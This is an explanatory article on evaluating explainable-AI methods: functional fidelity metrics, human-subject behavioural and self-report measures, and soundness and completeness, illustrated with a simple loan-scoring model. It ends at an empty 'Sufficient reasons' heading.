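# Objective and subjective evaluation of AI explanations: fidelity and soundness metrics, human performance, and reported trust

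## What are the ways to judge an AI explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. A neural network that reads X-rays or screens job applications can contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read its reasons directly from them. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, but two methods can explain the same output differently, so someone has to decide which explanation is better. This is harder than grading a model that labels photographs, because the correct labels are known but the correct explanation rarely is.

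In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) define an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. By this definition, an explanation has to be about the model, and a person has to be able to understand it. Much of the disagreement about evaluation arises because researchers test for one of these requirements and assume the other.

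### A loan model and its explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt-free + 0.2 × job tenure

Each input is 1 if the applicant meets the bank's condition (a high enough income, no debts, long enough in the job) and 0 otherwise. The score is 1.0 for an applicant who meets all three conditions and 0.8 for one who meets only the first two. This model is far simpler than real ones, so anybody can check an explanation of it against the formula.

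One way to explain a score is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its importance to the output. For the applicant who scored 1.0, an attribution could look like this:

| Input | Value | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Debt-free | 1 | 0.3 |
| Job tenure | 1 | 0.2 |

When the input is an image, the same idea produces a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the highest numbers.

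There are other ways to explain the same score. A surrogate is a simpler model, or a set of if-then rules, that imitates the original. One rule might be "if income is high and there are no debts, the score is at least 0.8". A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would lead the model to a different output. For example, with a low income, this applicant would have scored 0.5. Explanation by example presents similar cases with known outcomes, such as earlier applicants who gave the same answers and what happened to their loans. A written explanation gives the reasons in sentences, such as "the high income counted most". *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 100 papers on people who make decisions with AI help and found all of these forms in the experiments.

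The types of explanation that researchers study have changed. Feature importance was the most common type among the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 in which Nauta and colleagues found a new explanation method. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers 617 more recent papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Only 18% were mainly about attributions, while 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, which describe a model through concepts that people recognise. The methods used in practice have changed less. Of 34 researchers and practitioners surveyed by the same team, 70.6% had used feature attribution in a recent project.

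### Is it true, does it help, do people like it?

Suppose a second method explains the same applicant's score but swaps two of the numbers, giving 0.2 for income, 0.3 for being debt-free and 0.5 for job tenure. This table is wrong, although it looks just as neat and its numbers still add up to 1.0. Someone might compare it with the correct table in three different ways.

A researcher can test an explanation without human participants, and a score computed this way is called a functional metric. In the loan case, she changes the income input from 1 to 0 and the model's score drops by 0.5, which matches the first table and contradicts the second. This tests fidelity (also called faithfulness or correctness), which is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Fidelity is harder to express as a formula than the loan case suggests, because few real models have inputs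 whose effects are so easy to separate. Some other functional metrics, such as an explanation's length or its stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), have little to do with whether the explanation is true of the model.

She could instead give each table to a group of participants and ask them to predict the score of a new applicant who has a high income, no debts and has just changed jobs. Participants who follow the first table will correctly answer 0.8, while those who follow the second will answer 0.5. This task is called forward simulation. The share of correct predictions is a behavioural measure, which records what participants do in order to test whether the explanation helps them. Other behavioural measures record decisions, such as whether a loan officer who has the explanation accepts the model's good recommendations and rejects its bad ones.

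Or she could ask the participants to rate how well they understand the model, how much they trust it, or how satisfied they are with the explanation. These self-reports roughly measure whether people like the explanation. Participants couldn't tell from the swapped table itself that it is wrong, so they could easily rate it highly.

The swapped table could even earn higher marks than the correct one, because a loan officer who has always believed that a steady job matters most will find it more convincing. Researchers call this quality plausibility, and Nauta and colleagues collect many warnings against mistaking it for correctness. If an explanation looks unreasonable, the explanation method may be wrong or the model may really reason that way, and looking at the explanation cannot show which. They give the example of saliency maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a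 program that traces the outlines in a picture. The highlighted outline of an object looks like a sensible reason for naming the object, but an edge detector would highlight the same outline without any access to the model.

The same review gives other reasons for leaving people out of the evaluation: functional metrics cost less, allow direct comparison between methods, and do not favour simple explanations that happen to match what participants expected. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that explanations exist for people, and that ratings capture opinions about an explanation rather than its practical effect. They want researchers to measure whether explanations change what people do. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly consider fidelity necessary in most cases but rarely enough, and they want studies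 with people to measure performance on a concrete task rather than whether participants find the explanations plausible or satisfying.

That position seems right for claims that explanations are useful. Functional metrics still have a narrower use in checking whether an explanation is accurate. A participant's correct prediction doesn't prove this, because the participant may have guessed well or already known something about loans.

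### Two meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" can confuse new readers of this literature, because many researchers use it for whatever a computer can calculate alone. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) divides evaluation into "objective" approaches, which rely on automated metrics, and "human-centred" ones. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, call machine outcomes objective and human outcomes subjective. A survey of medical AI, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), justifies this usage on the grounds that results from experiments with people depend on which people the researchers select. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still makes the same division, and Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025),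 in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, give fidelity as their example of an objective metric.

Other researchers distinguish between objective and subjective measures within experiments on people. Lai and colleagues count a participant's accuracy at forward simulation (predicting the model's output) as objective and her rating of her own understanding as subjective. The "objective metrics" of Gyevnar and Towers all measure human performance, such as how often people correctly predict the next action of a software agent in a small grid world.

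Different papers can therefore put the same experiment in different categories. The 2020 review classes forward-simulation studies as human-centred, and so not as objective, while Lai and colleagues treat forward simulation as a standard objective measure. If a reader is told only that an explanation method "performed well on objective metrics", they cannot tell whether anyone saw its explanations.

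A 2025 seminar of XAI researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany addressed this ambiguity by labelling every criterion with the source of the measurement and its type. In the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly lists fidelity as objective with the model as its source, actual understanding as objective with a human source, and self-reported trust as subjective with a human source. These combinations are the functional metrics, behavioural measures and self-report measures described above, and the longer names avoid the ambiguity. The criteria needed organising because researchers had proposed so many. Timo Speith, one of the participants, had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI systems in 160 publications.

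### Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels

Many of these surveys classify evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is, a scheme borrowed from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

| Level | Participants and task | Families of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | No people; a formal definition stands in for the quality of the explanation | Functional metrics |
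| Human-grounded | Lay people on simplified tasks | Behavioural measures or self-report measures |
| Application-grounded | Domain experts on the real task, or on part of it | Mainly behavioural measures |

At the top level, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and the researcher would count their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help on the same task. Experts are expensive, so the human-grounded level uses lay people and a task that keeps the essence of the real one.

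The middle level, human-grounded evaluation, spans two of the three families. Doshi-Velez and Kim list three example experiments. In the first two, which have correct answers, participants predict the model's output or say what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. In the third, they see two explanations and choose the one they find better. That choice is a preference, so it belongs with the self-reports. A paper can therefore report a human-grounded evaluation without having tested participants' understanding.

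The bottom level, functionally grounded evaluation, also covers more than fidelity. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include sparsity, meaning that a model or explanation uses few features. Sparsity is a stand-in for being easy to understand. Dropping job tenure from the loan attribution would make it sparser but less accurate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, treats functionally grounded evaluation more narrowly, as a check on how well an explanation reflects the model.

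They wrote that functional evaluation, which relies on such stand-ins, is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, a condition later work has often ignored. They also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. To find out which stand-ins deserve confidence, they imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and human performance in the cells, from which researchers could work out what makes an explanation useful for a given task. They expected the table to be expensive, since every cell needs its own experiment. Nine years later, Moshkovitz and colleagues still complain that researchers optimise metrics such as faithfulness without checking whether these metrics correlate with usefulness in any application.

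### How often do researchers test explanations with people?

The most quoted figure for the share of explainability papers that include a human study is 0.7%. It comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team worked with a professional librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of research papers and preprints. They found 18,254 papers on explainability, of which 253 mentioned human evaluation and 128 had conducted some form of human study. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 40%, or perhaps 30% if they were being pessimistic.

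The search had two steps, both limited to titles and abstracts in English. The first step selected papers that contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" right next to "AI" or "machine learning". The second step kept only papers in which "human", "user" or "end-user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people then read and scored each of the 253 remaining papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found no human study in 109.

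The second step is the weak point because it can remove relevant papers. Its list of words does not include "study" or "participant", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 200 participants" would fail the filter unless it contained one of the listed phrases. "User study" is probably the most common name for this kind of work. A paper that describes its experiment only in the main text would fail too. The search also left out workshop papers and papers in other languages, so the count of 128 is a minimum. Suh and colleagues never scored the 18,001 papers that the filter removed, so their data do not support their statement that fewer than 8 in 1,000 of the papers without human keywords provide such evidence.

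The total of 18,254, by contrast, is too broad because it includes any paper with the right words in its abstract. A study that merely applies a standard attribution method to crop data would count as a paper that failed to test with people. Suh and colleagues concede that a refined search might yield a smaller total. They argue that the result would be striking even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, since only 7% of papers would then have tested with people.

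Other counts suggest that a factor of ten is not enough for work at the leading conferences. Nauta and colleagues found user studies in 1 in 5 of their 312 method papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues found them in 11% of their 617 papers, and in 19% to 20% of smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language. They had a language model answer fixed questions about what each paper claimed, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of a sample of 25. None of these samples covers the conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. A fair estimate is therefore that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at the main AI conferences include user studies. The 0.7% figure is best read as a lower bound for a much broader and more mixed literature.

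Even the higher figures for evaluation with people are well below those for computational evaluation. Of the same 617 papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness. One in three of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed offered only anecdotes, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable.

A count of human studies also combines measures of behaviour with measures of opinion, and good experiments with poor ones. Among the 128 papers that passed, Suh and colleagues found 13 that did not report how many people took part, and a number that relied on two or three experts. Many of the evaluations consisted essentially of a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the system was explainable.

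## How is fidelity computed, and can the score be trusted?

Researchers have no agreed formula for fidelity (also called faithfulness). Since they rarely know the correct explanation, they work out what should happen if an explanation were correct, then check whether it does. If a high income raises a loan score, removing the income should lower the score. Metrics check different consequences, so they can rank the same two explanations differently.

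The examples below reuse the loan model, 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt-free + 0.2 × job tenure, and the applicant who scores 1.0. The correct attribution is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the swapped one is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the formulas, f(x) is the model's output for the input x.

### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

A surrogate's fidelity, as *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes it, is its agreement with the model that it imitates. For yes-or-no decisions, that gives

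fidelity = inputs on which the surrogate and the model agree / inputs tested

Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5, and the surrogate is the rule "approve if income is high". Of the eight possible kinds of applicant, the rule disagrees with the bank only on people with a low income, no debts and a long job tenure, who reach 0.5 despite their income. The fidelity is 7/8 if all eight kinds are equally common, but only 1/2 if half of the applicants are of that one kind. The fidelity figure therefore means little unless the researcher also describes the inputs used to compute it.

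High agreement doesn't show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model, either. Suppose the applicants with high incomes are exactly those with long job tenures. The rule "approve if job tenure is long" then matches every decision the model makes, so it has perfect fidelity, but it gives applicants the wrong reason because job tenure has the smallest weight in the model's formula.

### Deletion and insertion curves

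The most popular metrics for feature attributions involve removing features and measuring how the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such metrics for images. In the deletion test, the researcher removes pixels in the order the saliency map ranks them, most important first, and plots the probability of the predicted class. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve.

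In the loan example, removing an input means setting it to 0. The correct attribution and the swapped one give opposite orders of removal:

| Order of removal | Scores | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|
| Income, debt-free, job tenure | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.40 |
| Job tenure, debt-free, income | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.60 |

The area is the average height of the curve over the three steps. In the top row, the steps have average heights of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.10, so the area is 0.40. Lower is better, so the correct attribution gets the better score.

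The insertion test instead starts from an empty input and restores the most important features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. The correct order gives 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, with an area of 0.60, and the swapped order gives an area of 0.40. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give the correct attribution 0.20 and the swapped one −0.20.

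Readers need to check what the vertical axis of a deletion curve shows, because it determines whether a higher or lower area is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots how often the predicted class changes, rather than that class's probability, so a higher deletion area is better, the reverse of the usual direction.

Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so an attribution of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 would also get 0.40 on deletion, although it greatly exaggerates the role of income. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours sharply concentrated saliency maps and insertion favours spread-out ones, which helps to explain why different methods rank first on the two metrics.

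### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Some explanations only select features, without giving them numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models, work with rationales, which are the snippets of a text that support an output. They define two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the rationale)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the rationale alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It has *low* sufficiency, because the model does nearly as well with the rationale alone. (The name is unfortunate.)

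In the original loan model these two always agree, since the contributions simply add up. They can part ways as soon as features interact. Change the model so that income and job tenure count only in combination:

score = 0.7 × income × job tenure + 0.3 × debt-free

For the same applicant, who still scores 1.0, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank two single-feature rationales differently. Removing income lowers the score to 0.3, so income has a comprehensiveness of 0.7, compared with 0.3 for being debt-free. Higher comprehensiveness is better, which makes income the better rationale on this measure. The ranking reverses for sufficiency, where lower is better. Income alone produces a score of 0, for a sufficiency of 1.0, while being debt-free alone produces 0.3, for a sufficiency of 0.7.

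Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, a metric described below. They argue that the reversals arise because people can read a rationale in two ways, not because of measurement error. A rationale can mean that the output depends on these features or that these features are enough to produce it, and the requirement to "be faithful to the model" doesn't specify which reading to test.

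### Metrics that also test the numbers

Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined, uses the sizes of the contributions as well as their order. The researcher picks a group S of features, replaces them with a baseline value such as 0, and notes how far the output drops. She repeats this for many groups of the same size and computes

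faithfulness correlation = correlation between (the sum of the contributions in S) and (f(x) − f(x with S replaced))

The best possible score is 1. Testing every group is usually impossible, since 100 features can form about 10²⁹ groups of 50. Bhatt and colleagues therefore sample groups at random and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate.

Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change. If I is the amount that the researcher subtracts from each input and φ the list of contributions, then

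infidelity = average of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where φ · I means multiplying each contribution by the change in its input and adding up the results. A perfect score is 0. The table applies these metrics to the loan model, removing one input at a time for the last two. Its right-hand column has an attribution of 5, 3 and 2, which is the correct one multiplied by ten.

| Metric | Better | Correct | Swapped | Ten times too large |
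|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 1.00 | −0.93 | 1.00 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 0.06 | 10.26 |

The correct attribution does better than the swapped one on all four metrics. Their results differ for the inflated attribution, which does perfectly on correlation but far worse than the swapped one on infidelity. The inflation is a problem for predicting the new score after a change of income, but not for identifying which feature mattered most.

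*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a simpler check of whether the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for the baseline. Explanation methods that guarantee this sum pass automatically. The swapped table also passes, because its numbers add up to 1.0.

### What should replace a removed feature?

Setting an input to 0 makes sense in the loan model because 0 means the applicant fails the condition, but a photograph has no pixel value that means "nothing here". Petsiuk and colleagues painted deleted regions a constant colour because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon.

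The choice of replacement value affects the result even for the loan model. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants have a high income, 50% have no debts and 10% have a long job tenure, and the researcher replaces a removed input with its average (0.9, 0.5 or 0.1) instead of 0. Removing income now lowers the score by only 0.05, while removing job tenure lowers it by 0.18. The deletion area is 0.85 for the correct attribution and 0.77 for the swapped one, so the swapped one counts as more faithful.

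Both results are correct. Income matters most when the applicant is compared with someone who meets none of the conditions. But high incomes are common among this bank's applicants, so compared with the average one, this applicant stands out for long job tenure.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same dependence in a real image classifier. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels, such as noise, a constant value or shuffled neighbouring pixels. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

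They also proved that this happens for any model that, like the loan formula, is a weighted sum. If removal sets features to zero, methods that multiply each feature's weight by its value get the best possible deletion score. If removal adds random noise, methods that use the weight alone get the best score. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* similarly shows that many existing explanation methods have optimal infidelity for some choice of perturbation. A researcher's choice of perturbation may therefore determine which method scores best.

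Sara Hooker and colleagues raised a second problem in 2019. A photograph with grey holes in it is "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything the model saw in training. If the model's confidence drops, the holes may have removed important evidence, or the picture may just be strange. Picard and colleagues measured how strange each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. The insertion score therefore mostly reflected how the classifier handles strange pictures, even though insertion had looked like the more dependable metric because its rankings changed less from one replacement to another.

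### Retraining the model without the features

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around strange inputs, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). The researcher removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left, and computes

accuracy loss = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

A large drop in performance suggests that the method found important features. The altered inputs are no longer outside the training distribution, because the new model was trained on inputs like them.

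But the retrained model may have learned to do the task differently. Suppose again that high incomes and long job tenures always go together. Once income is gone, the retrained model can rely on job tenure and lose little or no accuracy. ROAR would then rate income as unimportant, although it supplies half of this applicant's score in the original model. ROAR is therefore much weaker evidence about an explanation of one particular model than about which features the task requires. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their framework, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

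### Overlap with a known answer

Other researchers compare the explanation with an answer they already have. In the pointing game, someone has drawn a box around the object in each image, and the score is

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

where a hit means that the most important pixel lies inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the explanation and the marked region share by the total area that they cover. DeYoung and colleagues use the same ratio for words, and count a rationale as a match if the overlap with a human-marked one exceeds 0.5.

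These scores assume that the model uses the features people expect. Petsiuk and colleagues, who report pointing-game results themselves, give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road beneath it. A saliency map that highlights the road is correct, but it is penalised because the road is outside the box. DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with human rationales as evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Akter and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about tumour scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. Better overlap between the highlighted area and the tumour is evidence of where the explanation points, but doesn't show that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

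Overlap is much better evidence if the known answer comes from the model itself. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, use models with readable weights and define

ground-truth fidelity = features in both the explanation's top k and the model's top k / k

The swapped loan attribution scores 0 for k = 1, 1/2 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3, so the choice of k strongly affects the score in small models. The larger limitation is that models with readable weights least need explaining. For neural networks, Dai and colleagues use a perturbation test instead. They add a little noise to every feature outside the top k and measure how much the predicted probability changes. The change should be very small if the explanation found the features that matter.

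A compromise is to make artificial data whose labels follow known rules. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa generates tables of 10,000 rows and 48 features, in which a few features determine each label. The score combines how many of those features an explanation finds, how well it avoids including others, and whether its ranking is correct.

The weakness is that the rules describe the data, but the trained model may have learned something else. Moustafa chose 11 datasets, ranging from the one where a test model performed worst to the one where it performed best. Where the model performed badly, it presumably did not learn the rules, so an explanation that accurately described what it did learn would get a low score.

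### Testing the metrics on correct explanations

*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested whether four fidelity metrics would give perfect scores to explanations known to be correct.

Their models were decision trees, which reach an output through a series of checks on single pixels. The explanation of an output consisted of the pixels the tree had checked, weighted by impurity, a measure of how well each check separates the training examples. The images showed circles, squares and crosses, and the trees predicted a number calculated from the count of each shape. Each experiment used 50,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing the metrics. The images in one experiment had black backgrounds, so blacking out pixels produced few strange images, while those in the other had textured backgrounds, where black patches stand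 out.

| Metric | Score taken as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Faithfulness estimate is a correlation computed by removing one region at a time. Region perturbation is related to deletion and reports the area above the curve. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four metrics is reliable enough for real use.

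Some of these results are weaker evidence against the explanations than they seem. A perfect explanation can score below 1 on region perturbation because the output can take several steps to fall. Even the correct loan attribution leaves an area of only 0.60 above its deletion curve. Infidelity requires contributions in the same units as the model's output, which impurity weights are not, and the loan table above shows how a mismatch of scale can affect the score. The set of pixels in each explanation was certainly correct, but the weights were one of several possible choices.

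The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the explanations were equally exact in both experiments and the main difference was the background. Anyone who saw only the 0.30 would probably have blamed the explanation method. The scores also varied widely between images. Even on black backgrounds, faithfulness correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so a score for a single image is weak evidence.

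### Which metrics agree with each other?

In most applications nobody has correct explanations to test against, but researchers can still check whether different metrics rank explanation methods the same way. By 2023 this had become a research topic of its own, with work such as *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, by Brian Barr and colleagues, and the M4 benchmark, which was designed to evaluate attribution methods across several metrics, kinds of data and models.

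*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared a larger set of 17 metrics on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. It applied 13 attribution methods to four models and eight datasets, ranked the methods by each metric, and correlated the rankings. Nine of the metrics were meant to measure faithfulness.

| Faithfulness metrics | Agreement with the others |
|---|---|
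| Two areas based on deletion curves, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | Strong within this group |
| Sensitivity-n (removes random groups of features) | Moderate, about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | None |

Monotonicity failed because it can only be 0 or 1, and a single small bump in a curve makes it 0, as happened most of the time. Infidelity failed because it gave nearly the same score to almost every method. Saifullah and colleagues used a version of infidelity that adds noise directly to the inputs, so their result does not show that other versions fail.

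The strong agreement is encouraging, but it may be partly due to the set-up. The metrics that agreed all removed features in the same way, with the same replacement values, while infidelity did not. Many of the explanation methods used those replacement values too. Occlusion, which scored as the most faithful method overall, replaces parts of the input and records the change in the output, much as the metrics do. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* acknowledges a similar overlap for a method called Value Zeroing, which should in theory be unbeatable on deletion and insertion if the curve plots probability. A good score for such a method is partly due to this overlap.

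### Attempts to repair the metrics

Most of the recent repairs try to find a better replacement value. Saifullah and colleagues tried several candidates for each type of input, replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random, and chose the candidates that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that all the candidates remove information, so any extra loss probably comes from strange inputs. But Picard and colleagues found that, among the standard replacements they tested, those that kept images looking normal to the model also removed less information. So a replacement may reduce accuracy least because it leaves some of the evidence in place.

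They propose generating a blank image for each model by searching for a picture that produces zero activity in the layer just before the output. This image removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. They advise against using an image generator to fill the deleted areas. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, deletion will target the snow, and the generator will fill the gap with more snow.

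Another approach changes the model instead of the metric. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions on the input and those interventions are valid. Masking words is valid if the model saw masked text during training. Training on masked text directly addresses the problem of strange inputs, and unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that people will use. It doesn't work for a model that someone else has already trained without masks.

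A third group of repairs makes the comparison between explanation methods fairer. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* controls for how much of the input survives each method's perturbation, so that a method can't score higher simply by removing more. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) deletes segments of one fixed length, to avoid favouring methods that work at a finer or coarser scale. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* reports results under two kinds of perturbation, which takes little extra work and would expose many of the reversals that Picard and colleagues found.

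Researchers now optimise explanations for the fidelity metrics themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* searches for the attribution with the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves. The resulting attribution is a good guide to which pixels change the output under a given kind of perturbation. But its high score under that same perturbation isn't independent evidence that the explanation is right, because it was selected for that score.

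### What a fidelity score can support

A fidelity score can support the claim that one explanation did better than another under a stated procedure, meaning a particular model, set of inputs, replacement value and formula. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), for example, claims faithfulness only under its own protocol for perturbing images. A claim that one explanation is better becomes stronger if the ranking stays the same under several reasonable procedures.

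All eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues analyse use only the model's outputs, for the original input and for altered ones, so they don't directly measure the model's reasoning. For example, a program could store the eight possible loan scores in a list and look them up. It wouldn't weigh the inputs at all, yet the attribution 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would get exactly the same fidelity scores for this program as for the original formula.

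The choice of procedure depends on what people will do with the explanation. US law, for example, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved one and dividing the difference in risk score among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3 points, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method splits the 4 points equally, giving each of the two linked factors 2 points. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and recent applications.

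That notice is faithful in how it divides the difference. But correcting either of the linked factors would remove all 4 points, more than correcting anything listed on the notice would. If the bank's record of the applicant's credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

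## What do soundness and completeness measure?

An explanation can be unfaithful because it contains something false about the model or because it leaves something out, and a single fidelity score doesn't distinguish these errors. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) separates them using terms from formal logic, where a system is sound if it proves only true statements and complete if it can prove every true statement. An explanation's soundness is how far each part of it is true of the model ("nothing but the truth"), and its completeness is how much of the model it covers ("the whole truth").

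*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* defines fidelity as soundness and completeness together. By this definition, a faithful explanation is true of the model and gives enough information to work out the output from the input.

### Scoring the loan example

Suppose an explanation tells the loan applicant that income, job tenure and age decided her score. The bank's formula ignores age, so two of the three named features are real, and the explanation is 2/3 sound. Income and job tenure carry 0.5 and 0.2 of a total weight of 1.0, so it is 0.7 complete. Other explanations of the same score show that the two properties can vary separately:

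| Features named | Soundness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Income, job tenure, age | 2/3 | 0.7 |
| Income, debt-free, job tenure, age | 3/4 | 1 |
| Income, debt-free, job tenure | 1 | 1 |

This scoring is only an illustration, and it counts features for soundness but weights for completeness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, define similar ratios:

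soundness = attribution given to features that the model uses / all attribution given

completeness = predictive information in the named features / all predictive information that the model uses

If the explanation gives income, job tenure and age equal attributions, and the weights stand for predictive information, these formulas also produce 2/3 and 0.7. If age gets only a tenth of the attribution, soundness rises to 0.9. But neither ratio measures whether each feature's attribution is correct. The swapped attribution includes the correct features and no others, so it scores 1 on both.

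Many attribution papers use "completeness" differently, to mean that the contributions add up to the right total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) examines methods that have this property and a related one called linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It shows that, without strong extra assumptions, these methods are not guaranteed to help a user beat random guessing about how a moderately flexible model responds to changed inputs. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) adds that even a poor saliency map can be rescaled until its values add up to the right total.

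### The precision of a rule

For an if-then rule, a simple measure of soundness is precision, the share of the inputs covered by the rule for which the model gives the stated output. Four of the eight possible kinds of applicant have a high income. The bank that approves everyone who scores at least 0.5 approves all four, so the rule "if income is high, approve" has a precision of 1. The rule "if there are no debts, approve" has a precision of 3/4, because the bank rejects debt-free applicants who meet neither of the other conditions.

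A rough measure of completeness is the share of approvals that the rule accounts for. The bank approves five kinds of applicant, and the income rule covers four of them. As a surrogate for the bank's decisions, the rule had a fidelity of 7/8. Its soundness of 1 and completeness of 4/5 show that its one error is an omission.

Like a surrogate's fidelity, precision depends on the inputs tested, but it takes little computation to estimate. With 1,000 random inputs, the estimate will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true value. Sampling cannot prove that a rule has no exceptions. A rule that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to Anchors, a well-known method that searches for such rules, because its results come without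 a proof.

### Sufficient reasons

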